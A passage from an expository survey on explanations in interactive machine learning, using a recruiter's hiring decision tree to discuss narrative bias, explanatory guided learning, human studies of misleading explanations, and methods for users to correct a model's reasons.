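In the past records, experience looks almost sufficient and the test minor. This is because seven years is the only amount of experience that occurs with both a pass and a fail, so the records rarely show the test changing anything. Over all combinations, the test matters slightly more than experience. The paper warns that a summary fitted to sparse data can miss interactions between attributes that only show up when more of the possible cases are present.

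### Mistakes that the model never asks about

Even a perfect explanation of every case the user sees can leave a false impression of the model if the model chooses the cases. In active learning, the model selects records for the user to label, usually those where its predictions are least certain. Some versions also show the model's prediction and a local explanation for each record. The user then judges the model by these cases, which exclude the regions where its predictions are wrong but highly confident. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso call this distortion narrative bias.

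Suppose the company starts a trainee scheme, and the recruiter would now hire people with no experience who passed the test. The tree still labels them Reject, with a smoothed confidence of 0.86. Its confidence is lowest, at 0.75, for experienced applicants who failed, so a system that shows the recruiter uncertain cases will start with them. Each time, the recruiter sees a correct rule and confirms Reject, and has no reason to suspect that the model is rejecting every potential trainee.

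The three researchers built an artificial dataset to produce this effect, with 941 blue points spread over a square and 100 red points in 25 small clusters. The classifier started with five labelled points, which covered a few red clusters at most, so it confidently labelled the rest of the square blue. After 140 questions chosen by uncertainty, new ones were still about the edges of clusters already found.

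The F1 score is the easiest way to measure narrative bias. For each label, it combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of matching cases that receive the label. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers average it over the labels.

bias = F1 on the queried cases − F1 on the test set

A positive number means that the queries make the model look better than the test set does. The paper's formal definition uses losses instead of F1 scores, so the same bias comes out negative, because the loss is lower on the queries than on the test set. The reported results use the F1 version.

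Skeptical learning partly protects users from missing the model's confident mistakes. Frank's user labels every applicant who arrives, so if the model is confidently wrong about a trainee, the recruiter's Hire label will contradict its prediction and probably trigger a challenge. She may form too low an opinion of the model, since she sees explanations only when its prediction differs from her label. But mistakes about kinds of applicant who rarely apply stay hidden, and so do mistakes that she and the model share. The phone system's users are more likely to miss confident mistakes, because in its later stage the system asks for labels only when the model's confidence is low.

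A score on held-out cases would give the recruiter a more balanced estimate of accuracy. But it wouldn't show where the errors are, and a set drawn from past applicants might contain no trainees. She can spot the problem by reading "5 years or less: Reject" in the tree.

### Explanatory guided learning

Popordanoska and colleagues propose to let the person choose the cases and to use a global overview as a guide. They call this explanatory guided learning:

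1. The system trains the model on the current records.
2. It fits a surrogate and shows the user its rules, each with the cases it covers.
3. The user looks for a mistake, either by scanning the cases or by finding a wrong rule and thinking of an exception to it.
4. The user supplies one or more such cases with the correct labels.
5. The system adds them to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the user has no more time to give.

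Looking for a wrong rule suits an expert, who may have only a dozen rules to check instead of thousands of cases. The recruiter could object to the first leaf and add a trainee with no experience, a pass and the label Hire. If the system refits the hiring tree with this record, the new tree tests for a pass first and has four leaves, one of them based only on the trainee. The recruiter then has to read the overview again. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) points out that a tree can change notably when it is retrained on new data.

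A user who is shown a surrogate corrects the surrogate's errors, which the model may not share. For example, the recruiter might look at the two-leaf surrogate from earlier and object that she rejects experienced people who fail the test. The model already rejects them too, so her example teaches it little, and she underrates the model. The system can catch this by running the model on her example before counting the example as a mistake.

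The paper also gives a guarantee, which splits the model's final error into parts. Imagine a perfect model and its summary. A supervisor who keeps correcting the current summary can at best make it identical to the perfect model's summary. Two gaps remain: the current model may differ from its summary, and the perfect model may differ from its own. If ρ is the largest disagreement between any model under consideration and its summary, then:

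model's error ≤ disagreement between the two summaries + 2ρ

The correction process brings the first term to zero, so the error is at most 2ρ. If summaries are always at least 95% faithful, ρ is 0.05 and the model could still be wrong in up to 10% of cases. At 80% the limit is 40%, a very weak guarantee for a choice between two labels. The process does need fewer examples, because there are fewer possible summaries than possible models to tell apart. The proof also relies on an ideal supervisor, an algorithm that can compare the two summaries over every possible case. A recruiter can't do that, so the result is better read as an argument that the method can work in principle and a reason to care about fidelity.

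### What HINTER achieved with simulated supervisors

HINTER is a rule-based version of explanatory guided learning. It summarises the classifier with rules, usually between 5 and 30, taken from a decision tree fitted to the classifier's labels. The summary's F1 against the classifier started high, fell a little as the classifier became more complex, and usually stayed above 80%. The two-leaf hiring surrogate scores 0.83 on the same measure but ignores one of the model's two attributes.

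The experiments used the artificial dataset and 15 public ones. Each classifier started with five labelled records and received 100 more, one at a time, from a simulated supervisor. The supervisor knew the correct labels, picked the least accurate rule about 90% of the time, and returned a random mistake from among the cases it covered. One rival, guided learning, also has the person supply the examples, but without any explanation. F1 here is the average over the whole run:

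| Method | Synthetic: F1 | Synthetic: bias | German credit: F1 | German credit: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, uncertain cases | 0.52 | +0.34 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Active learning, uncertain and typical cases | 0.55 | +0.30 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Guided learning | 0.47 | +0.06 | 0.59 | +0.02 |
| HINTER | 0.70 | −0.69 | 0.53 | −0.53 |

HINTER's lead on the synthetic data is large, but the researchers designed that dataset to defeat active learning. HINTER came last on the German credit data. It had the best or joint best F1 on nine of the 16 datasets, and most of the differences were small.

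HINTER's bias scores are less impressive than they look. On the German credit data, its F1 was 0.53 and its bias was −0.53, so its F1 on the queried cases was zero. This is inevitable when the method asks the supervisor to find mistakes and the supervisor always finds one. The negative score does mean that the queries didn't make the classifier look better than it was. But it doesn't measure whether a person who read the rules would form an accurate opinion of the classifier, which is the real concern behind narrative bias.

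The same results suggest that queries that make the model look better than it is may be less common than the synthetic example implies. Both kinds of active learning had a negative bias on 12 of the 16 datasets, which makes sense because a model that queries uncertain cases will often get them wrong. The danger is greatest when a rare group, such as the trainees, falls in a region where the model is confident but wrong.

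Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less attentive supervisors, who picked the worst rule only 50–80% of the time. Performance stayed close to that with an attentive supervisor, and on the German credit data, less attention improved it. Repeatedly choosing mistakes from the worst rule may give the classifier too many odd cases and too few ordinary ones, so a builder might want to mix in some randomly chosen records.

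The same three researchers had already tried the idea in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), with a summary made of ten clusters instead of rules. Each cluster had a typical case and the model's label for it, so the overview was rather like a set of exemplars for the whole model. This version also beat active learning by a wide margin on the synthetic data. Neither paper tested the method on people. The simulated supervisors could look up which rules were wrong without having to understand them, while a recruiter has to work that out from her own knowledge.

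### The effort of reading an overview

Overviews take time to read, and some kinds of complexity slow readers more than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this with hand-written rule sets that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a changed fact would affect it. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many newly defined concepts the rules contained.

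New concepts slowed people down more than repeated conditions did. In an earlier report of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each additional concept added about 8 seconds to the response time in one of the two settings and about 5 in the other. Participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring combination of conditions than when they gave it a name, although the researchers had expected names to save time. An overview for the recruiter should therefore probably repeat "more than 5 years and passed the test" rather than coin a term such as "strong applicant".

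Accuracy hardly changed with complexity because participants took longer over the harder rule sets. This is encouraging, but they had no other work to do. A recruiter who needs 15 seconds per rule would take seven and a half minutes to read an overview of 30 rules. With forty files waiting, she may well skim it, and the accuracy figures would then no longer apply.

Popordanoska and colleagues accept that overviews demand more effort than local explanations, but argue that the effort is worthwhile where overestimating a bad model would have serious consequences. To reduce the effort, they suggest that the system could cover only the regions where mistakes are serious, or show coarse rules first and let the user zoom in on suspicious ones. With the two-leaf surrogate, the recruiter would see "more than 5 years: Hire" with a fidelity of 71%, open that rule, and find the split on the test result.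 Zooming in also lowers ρ where she looks, so this approach improves the guarantee as well as shortening the reading time.

They also suggest showing local explanations by default and an overview only periodically, at the user's request, or when new labels stop changing the model much. The last condition can mean that the system keeps asking about cases it already handles well, or that the user has misunderstood the model. The researchers left all of these schemes for future work.

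Frank already interrupts the user at regular intervals to check group fairness, which would be a good time to show an overview. The recruiter is then looking at her decisions as a whole, and a difference between groups is easier to investigate when she can also see the rules. Between checks, the system could show her only the leaves whose label, conditions or number of supporting decisions had changed since she last looked.

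## Choosing what to show: what each explanation reveals and hides

A recruiter with forty files waiting won't read every explanation of the suggestion for 9y, so the system has to choose what to show first. The table compares the options, using 8y as the conflicting past decision because all five past Hires support this suggestion equally and 8y is one of the two most similar to 9y.

| What the recruiter sees | Question it answers | What it leaves out | What she may wrongly conclude | What would expose the error |
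|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: more than 5 years and a pass, so Hire | Which conditions lead to Hire? | How many past decisions support the rule | Hiring such applicants is a long-established practice | The overview, with only five records on the Hire leaf |
| Exemplars: 8y and 10y | Which similar applicants does the model also label Hire? | Which attributes the model used | Long experience is enough | A counter-exemplar with a failed test, 9n |
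| Counter-exemplar: 5y | Which similar applicant does the model label Reject? | Other changes that also lead to Reject | Anyone with more than 5 years is a Hire | The rule, which also requires a pass |
| Conflicting past decision: 8y, hired | Which past decision most supports Hire over her Reject? | Other decisions that support Hire just as much | Correcting 8y would end the disagreement | The exemplars, which include other Hires |
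| Overview: the whole tree | How does the model treat every kind of applicant? | The individual decisions behind each leaf | Experience matters most because the tree asks about it first | 9n again, since a failed test alone turns Hire into Reject |

The pairings in the last column follow from the structure of the hiring tree. They still need testing with recruiters, because a second explanation takes time to read and could confuse them.

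An omission does less harm if the user notices it. In interviews about bird identification for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), eight people described explanations that showed similar pictures as rather uninformative, and some were frustrated that the pictures didn't show which features the AI had used. Someone with that complaint is unlikely to conclude from seeing 8y and 10y of experience that long experience is enough. The greater risk is that users fill the gap without realising it.

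### Reading too much into an accurate explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people fill such gaps. Their 200 participants were UK crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The model was a decision tree for about half of them and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, for the rest. Both allow exact explanations, so the researchers could rule out poor fidelity as a cause of misunderstanding.

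Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, as a tree or an equation
- a chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual, such as "had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, you would have been low risk"

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and could mark each one as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other was about something the explanation didn't cover, so the right answer was always "cannot infer".

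On the first kind of statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the second kind, they did best with the counterfactual, but were right only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. With the importance chart and with the model itself, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

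Two of the errors could easily occur in the hiring system. Participants tended to assume that the measurements in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and that the first question in a tree concerned the most important measurement. The recruiter could make the first error with 5y. The recruiter could make the second with the overview, although the hiring tree could give the same labels with its questions in the other order. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a counterfactual indirectly misleading if it leads the user to a false conclusion about other features. That would be true of 5y if the recruiter concluded from it that the test doesn't matter.

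Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, but this is less certain than the low scores themselves. Someone confused by a counterfactual might choose "cannot infer" because they had no better answer, and get credit for recognising its limits. The researchers found that participants with low confidence chose that option only slightly more often than average (1.95 times against 1.88), which counts against this objection. But they compared participants with each other, and the objection is about differences between explanations. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder.

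Xuan and colleagues think it is impractical to print each explanation's limits beside it, because any one explanation leaves out too much. They suggest pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps, as in the last column of the table, but leave it to future work to test whether this reduces misinterpretation. For 9y, the easiest pair is probably 5y and 9n side by side.

### When the explanation is wrong

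The participants in that study saw only accurate explanations of correct predictions. A surrogate or a search for similar cases can also return a poor explanation of a good suggestion, or a convincing explanation of a bad one. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested all four combinations with 136 people who identified birds from photographs. A short test sorted the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For each of twelve birds, participants named the species, saw the AI's label with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was right about six of the birds.

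Some participants saw the three training images most similar to the photograph, without their species names, and others saw a sentence describing the bird. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it matched the AI's label, even if that label was wrong. So when the AI named the wrong species, three pictures of that species could be a correct explanation. In an incorrect set, at least two pictures showed a different species from the one the AI named.

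Some experts first named the right bird and then saw a wrong label. When the example pictures didn't fit that label, the experts kept their right answer at an average rate of 0.57. When they saw three pictures that did fit, the rate was only 0.29. The matching pictures made the wrong label more persuasive, just as exemplars made a wrong diagnosis more convincing in the skin-lesion survey.

Part of the gap between 0.57 and 0.29 may arise because some explanations counted as incorrect still showed the right species. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three example pictures showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation counted as incorrect because it didn't fit the label. By the paper's count, the pictures failed to match the photographed bird in only 40% of the cases where both label and explanation were wrong. So in many of these cases the experts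 may have been responding to useful evidence, not just to a mismatch that made them suspicious.

When the AI's label was right but the example pictures didn't fit it, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right label less often, by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop for experts was 0.16, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.10). Across all the birds, non-experts who saw example pictures were right 49% of the time when the pictures fitted the label and 37% when they didn't. The differences for sentences were smaller, and adding words such as "definitely" or "might be" had no measurable effect.

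*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, adds that the effect of each kind of explanation depends on cognitive style, such as whether a person thinks more in words or in images. It also reports a bird-identification study with 136 participants and much the same procedure, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, went further and used explanations unrelated to the predictions. Their 80 participants judged whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw an explanation. The researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and had ChatGPT justify the prediction as if it were based on that line.

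These bogus explanations had little visible effect on decisions. Both groups switched to the AI's answer in 8% of disagreements on average. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without. Yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of the differences in switching or in opinions of the AI were significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Participants in both groups switched so rarely that the experiment could hardly have detected a moderate effect. The more useful finding is that no participant pointed out that some explanations mentioned information the AI couldn't have had, such as the singer's delivery.

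Other work finds that misleading explanations can worsen decisions even when the advice is correct. In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations, which influenced participants so strongly that they didn't verify the advice. The researchers call this the XAI (explainable AI) halo effect. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, contrasts it with the white-box paradox, in which people accept wrong advice because its reasoning looks clear.

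*Don't be Fooled* (2024), with 160 participants, also found a "misinformation effect" when incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice. The harm may extend to later cases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect text explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. This would be especially serious in skeptical learning, because the recruiter goes on to label more applicants. If she picks up a false rule from a poor surrogate and applies it to them, her decisions will teach the model that rule.

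### Where the results disagree

Bad text explanations clearly did harm in the architecture experiment but made little difference in the bird experiment. The evidence on trust is also mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites studies in which even incorrect explanations raised trust, and others in which nonsensical ones lowered it. Spillner and colleagues saw hints of both effects in a single experiment. The group with explanations reported more trust in the AI but rated it less likely to pick the next winner.

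Much of the disagreement is probably because the experiments define a wrong explanation differently. Morrison and colleagues use the term for an explanation that doesn't fit the AI's label, while Spillner and colleagues use it for a plausible story with no connection to the model. A knowledgeable person can sometimes spot a mismatch with the label, but they would need to know how the model works to spot an invented story. A designer therefore can't assume that users will catch a bad surrogate rule just because experts reacted to bird explanations that didn't match the label.

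People aren't very good at judging the quality of explanations. *Painting the black box white* (2022) found, in an experiment with readers of heart traces, that higher ratings of an explanation were associated with more changes from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. The researchers suggest that the readers couldn't reliably tell correct explanations from wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that most people who see correct advice with a flawed explanation try to reconcile the two before they doubt the advice. They are more likely to question the advice when a visual and a written explanation conflict. This gives some support to showing two different kinds of explanation, provided the system doesn't hide conflicts between them.

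Familiarity with the subject also matters. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people explanations by example for a classifier of handwritten digits. Participants' judgements of the classifier's correctness and the examples' helpfulness changed dramatically between familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script. A recruiter knows her applicants' field, so results from people guessing at unfamiliar images may not apply to her. But consistent pictures of the wrong species misled the birders despite their expertise.

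So few of Spillner's participants may have switched because they committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which the researchers suspect made them more attached to their own. In skeptical learning the user always answers first, and the students in the Trento trial also mostly kept their own labels. The danger in such a system may therefore be that users keep wrong answers as much as that they give up correct ones, although the experts in the bird study also answered first and still gave up many correct answers.

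*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) similarly criticizes two earlier experiments on explanations and trust for using different techniques in different domains, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the form of explanation. A designer can't rank a rule, exemplars and a past decision by how often they mislead until someone compares them on the same disagreements.

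### Consistency with past decisions is not correctness

The bird experiments had a correct answer that didn't depend on the participants, but the hiring model has only the recruiter's final labels to learn from. All the explanations in the table describe that model, so at best they show that Hire fits the way she has decided before, not that 9y would be good at the job.

This matters more for a steady bias than for random slips, which a model can average out. Suppose the file also records whether an applicant has changed careers, and one leaf of the tree holds five experienced career changers who passed the test. All five should have been hired, but the tree gives the leaf whichever label most of them received. If the recruiter wrongly rejects 10% of such applicants through carelessness, the chance that she rejected at least three of the five, and that the tree therefore learns to reject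 such applicants, is under 1%. If she wrongly rejects 80% of them because she undervalues career changers, the chance is 94%.

Suppose a career changer with nine years of experience and a pass now applies. The interview impresses the recruiter and, for once, she enters Hire. The model suggests Reject, so she asks why. The rule lists the career change as a condition for Reject. The exemplars are career changers she turned down, the conflicting past decision is one of those rejections, and the overview has a Reject leaf for applicants like this one. The explanations are all accurate and agree with each other, but their agreement adds no support for Reject because they all come from the same few decisions. She may well find the reasons convincing, since they are her own, and withdraw the only decision that went against her bias.

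No second explanation from the table would expose this error. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses decision theory to explain part of the problem. A person with no relevant prior knowledge can't judge whether a prediction or its explanation is correct unless the explanation includes direct information about the truth, such as the probability that the prediction is right. The recruiter has prior knowledge, but the model learned from decisions she made with that same knowledge. Showing the model's confidence wouldn't help either, because a figure of 0.86 estimates how she would label such an applicant.

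Some researchers propose showing users arguments for more than one answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) recommends offering explanations for different conclusions, including contradictory ones, to make decision-makers more accountable. Fregosi plans to test this approach on at least 50 clinicians and medical students, who will see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. An exploratory study gave encouraging results, but Fregosi expects a single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses because it is less ambiguous.

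Competing arguments could stop the recruiter from passively accepting a Reject suggestion. But if she has never hired a career changer, the system has no past Hire to cite in the argument for hiring one. Fregosi's justifications aren't necessarily factual, and an invented argument for Hire would give the recruiter something to think about but no evidence.

She needs information from outside the loop. A second recruiter could label some of the same files without seeing her decisions or the model's suggestions. If the two recruiters disagree about career changers much more than about other applicants, the policy needs discussion, though this comparison won't reveal a bias they share. Later job performance is better evidence, but it exists only for people the company hired, so it can't show how the rejected career changers would have done. Frank's group-fairness check can reveal that career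 changers are hired less often, but someone then has to decide whether the difference is justified.

### Choosing by the user's purpose

The best explanation depends on what the recruiter wants to do, and the system can let her choose. Three buttons would be enough: "Check this applicant", "Review an earlier decision" and "Review the policy". The first is the sensible default because a challenge always begins with a single case.

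To check one case, the system should help her find a fact that settles the disagreement:

1. Show the rule with the number of past decisions for and against it. For 9y that is five Hires and no Rejects.
2. Add the nearest counter-exemplar for each attribute that can change the label on its own, here 5y and 9n.
3. Ask her to confirm the attributes in the rule against the file. If she misread the test result, she can correct her label and stop.
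4. Ask whether she knows anything relevant that the file doesn't record. If she does, she has a good reason to keep her Reject.
5. Show exemplars only if she asks for them, with her own decision beside the model's label.

Exemplars come last because the bird and skin-lesion studies suggest that a row of matching cases can make even a wrong label convincing. If the rule comes from a surrogate and fails the fidelity checks, the system should leave it out and start with the counter-exemplars.

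To find an old mistake, the recruiter needs to see individual records, which a rule hides. The system should start with the conflicting past decision and its date, then show the past decisions closest to it, whatever their labels. If 8y is the only Hire among several similar Rejects, a mistake is plausible. In the hiring data 10y was hired too, so the recruiter would need a reason to think that 8y was different. Once she says whether hiring 8y was a mistake or the policy has changed, the system can refit the tree and show her whether the suggestion for 9y changes.

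An audit of the policy should start with the overview, with each leaf showing its record count and, if the tree is a surrogate, its fidelity to the model. The audit is best done away from any live case, because a recruiter who has just disagreed with the model about 9y will tend to read the tree as evidence for one side. She or a supervisor can pick out leaves that look wrong or have few records and open the decisions behind them. The second recruiter should get a random sample of files from every leaf, including those where the model is confident, because a sample of uncertain cases could bring back narrative bias. Where the two recruiters disagree, a supervisor should settle the standard before anyone corrects the labels.

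The purpose of an explanation can also change. If the recruiter rejects the same rule for a second applicant, she may know something about the whole group that isn't in the file, so this is a good time to offer her the overview.

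## Letting the user correct an explanation

Suppose the recruiter had entered Hire for 9y. The tree also predicts Hire, so Frank would store the label without prompting her. But she may have chosen Hire for the nine years of experience alone, because she no longer trusts the attitude test, whereas the tree predicts Hire only for people who passed it. This difference becomes visible only when the recruiter enters Hire for an experienced applicant who failed the test and the tree predicts a different label.

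In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues describe an expert who agrees with a model's output but not with its reason. She can't express this disagreement by accepting or rejecting a label, but an explanation at least lets her notice the problem. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) showed 17 students three training sessions of a program that was learning to classify small images. The images and predictions were the same each time. Six students believed that the program had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 11 when the explanations came to match the rule, and two when the explanations never matched it.

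Once the user has noticed a bad reason, she could correct it in several ways, which have very different effects on the model:

| Correction | Hiring example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a value in the current case | The file lists a pass, but 9y failed | None, but the system recomputes this one suggestion |
| Mark an attribute as irrelevant | The test shouldn't count | The system retrains it with altered copies of the case, or without the attribute |
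| Mark an attribute as important | Experience matters most | The system retrains it with a preference for that attribute |
| Change a threshold | More than 3 years is enough, not 5 | None if the system lays the new rule over the model |
| Write a set of rules | A new hiring policy | The rules become the starting point for a new model |

### Teaching the model with altered copies

CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's method, turns a complaint about a reason into training data.

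1. The system picks an unlabelled case, usually one that the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label. An explainer called LIME fits a simple weighted sum around the case and shows which attributes counted most.
3. The user checks both. If the label is wrong, she corrects it and the system doesn't ask about the reason. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the attributes that the model shouldn't have used.
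4. For each marked attribute, the system makes one or more copies of the case. It changes that attribute and keeps everything else, including the label.
5. The system adds the case and its copies to the training data and fits the model again.

If the recruiter marks the test result as irrelevant for 9y, the system stores 9y as a Hire and adds an invented applicant with nine years, a fail and the label Hire. This copy contradicts 9n, a real applicant with the same values whom she rejected. The outcome depends on how many copies the system adds:

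| Copies added | Experienced applicants who failed | Smoothed probability of Hire for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 Rejects | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 Rejects, 1 Hire | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2 Rejects, 2 Hires | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 Rejects, 3 Hires | 0.57 |

After one copy, the tree still rejects everyone who failed the test. Three copies change the leaf to Hire, but only if the tree keeps its three leaves. If it can grow a fourth, it will split the people who failed by experience, at eight years, and still reject those with less. The recruiter meant that the test never matters, but the tree would ignore it only above eight years. Showing her 9n then would help, since she may want to relabel that record too.

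The published results look much better than this. Teso and Kersting added a small patch to a corner of each of 70,000 pictures of clothing. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 98% of the training pictures correctly, but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%. However, the researchers knew where every patch was and corrected every training picture. A recruiter would correct only a few cases and miss some of the attributes that the model wrongly used.

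### Corrections that don't take

Another of their experiments used images that each obeyed either both of two rules or neither, so the labels alone couldn't determine which rule the model should learn. A simulated user marked pixels as irrelevant according to one of the rules. These corrections had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which could fit all the data while still using both rules, but worked well on a version designed to use few features.

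A small calculation shows how a model can absorb a correction without changing. Imagine a linear model that suggests Hire when this score is above 0:

score = years of experience − 6.5 + (2 if the applicant passed)

A support vector machine is trained to give every Hire in its training data a score of at least 1. Here 9y scores 4.5 and its altered copy, with a fail, scores 2.5. The copy already meets the requirement, so adding it leaves the weights unchanged. But the test still decides the outcome for someone with six years, who scores 1.5 with a pass and −0.5 with a fail. An altered copy of 6y would have changed the weights. A builder who uses this method should therefore generate copies near the model's boundary, and Teso and Kersting suggest something similar as future work.

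### Steering a tree learner directly

With a decision tree, the system can change how the learner chooses its questions. In Query-by-Browsing, the user picks wanted and unwanted rows of a database table, and a tree learner infers a query that separates them. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a version in which the user can also mark columns and cells. The learner leaves out any column marked "ignore" and, when comparing possible questions, multiplies the score of a column marked important by a fixed factor.

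Marking a single cell affects the tree much less than ignoring a whole column, because the adjustment at each question depends on the share of records there that have such a mark. If the recruiter marks the test as unimportant for 9y alone, the mark covers one record in 13 at the first question and one in eight among applicants with more than 5 years, so the tree will probably still use the test. If she ignores the whole column, the result is a two-leaf tree that suggests Hire for everyone with more than 5 years, including 7n and 9n. Dix warns that the algorithm can't always follow the user's preferences.

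Dix and colleagues suggest another use of reasons, in skeptical learning. When the system challenges a decision by showing a similar case with a different label, the user could reply with a difference between the two. Suppose the recruiter rejects 9y although she hired 8y, and explains that 9y changes jobs every few months. The system would then have to build a tree that considers job changes before it labels 9y. If the file contains employment dates, the system could train a separate classifier to recognise frequent job changes and use its output as a new attribute. If she learned about the job changes in the interview, the file would first need a new field for them. The paper doesn't test these proposals on users.

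### Laying rules over the model

Retraining takes time and may not produce the change the user wanted. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) leave the model unchanged and store the user's edits in a separate layer. In their loan example, a bank lowers its age requirement from over 30 to over 26, but a model trained on old decisions keeps rejecting people aged 27 to 30.

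Suppose the recruiter changes "more than 5 years" to "more than 3 years" in the Hire rule, and an applicant with four years and a pass applies:

1. The model predicts Reject.
2. The system finds that the applicant meets the edited rule but not the original one.
3. It changes the four years to six in a temporary copy, just past the original threshold.
4. It runs the unchanged model on the copy, gets Hire, and returns that as the suggestion.

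The system runs the model again to check whether experience was the obstacle, rather than simply replacing Reject with Hire. If an opaque model also rejects applicants without a required licence, it will still reject the altered copy of an unlicensed applicant. The overlay then returns both the model's label and the label from the user's rule. If the interface displayed only the model's label, the recruiter would not know why her rule had no effect.

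The edit takes effect with the next applicant, which suits a sudden change of policy. But the underlying model keeps the old threshold, so an explanation taken directly from the tree will contradict the suggestion on the screen. Daly and colleagues also assume that users' rules never conflict, which won't hold for long if several recruiters can add them. They describe the overlay as a patch and don't expect it to beat a model trained on enough correct labels.

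### Editing a tree that stands in for a network

CoExplain, which Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) present in *Editable XAI*, lets the user rewrite the whole explanation and builds a new model from it. The system fits a surrogate tree to a neural network, and the user edits that tree or writes a new one. CoExplain then converts the user's tree into a network with the same structure. Each question becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. To join two conditions, the network computes

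max(0, p + q − 1)

where p and q are 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone with nine years and a pass gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for Hire, and someone with nine years and a fail gets 0. The real network uses a smooth curve in place of the sharp step from 0 to 1, so that training can shift the thresholds.

The user can then ask the system to improve the rules, either by adjusting only the thresholds or by also reorganising the tree. Training minimises three penalties together: one for errors on the data, one for predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and one for the number of edits between the new tree and hers. She sets the weights of the last two with sliders and can accept all or part of the result.

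Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 university students, using tasks that involved predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They trained the model on one part of each dataset and gave the students guideline rules based on the other, so the students had a reason to disagree with the model. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it without help, and the third used CoExplain.

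| Average result | Read only | Edit without help | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the model's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline rules | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing moved the model towards the guidelines but considerably reduced its accuracy on the original data, and CoExplain recovered about half of the loss. The students who edited also predicted the model's output much better than the readers did. For heart disease, with the tree on screen, the editors were right 93–94% of the time, against 74% for the readers. Some of that gap comes from the study's design, since the editors were predicting the output of rules they had written themselves, while the readers had a model that contradicted the guidelines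 they had just been given.

The researchers also estimated how many labels would produce the same result. On the heart data, a simulated person had to label 148 of 460 cases, which would take about 16 minutes, before ordinary retraining matched CoExplain. This suggests that a rule carries far more information than a label. However, the students could consult the guideline rules, while a recruiter would have to work out her own.

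Students accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggested edits. The suggestions may have been good, but one student, after the system repeatedly dropped the age attribute, decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that users will rely too much on the system, and the opposite risk that overconfident users will insist on bad rules. They hope that training on data will correct some of users' mistakes. This safeguard could backfire in skeptical learning, because the data consists of the user's own past decisions. If a recruiter who used to reject career changers deletes that condition from the tree, the system may well suggest putting it back.

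### Switching detected features on and off

A much larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested corrections that affect only the current case. Its models first detect features that people can recognise, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then compute a label from those features alone. If a model misses the stripes, the user can switch that feature on and see whether the label changes. The correction doesn't change the model, which can make the same mistake on the next bird.

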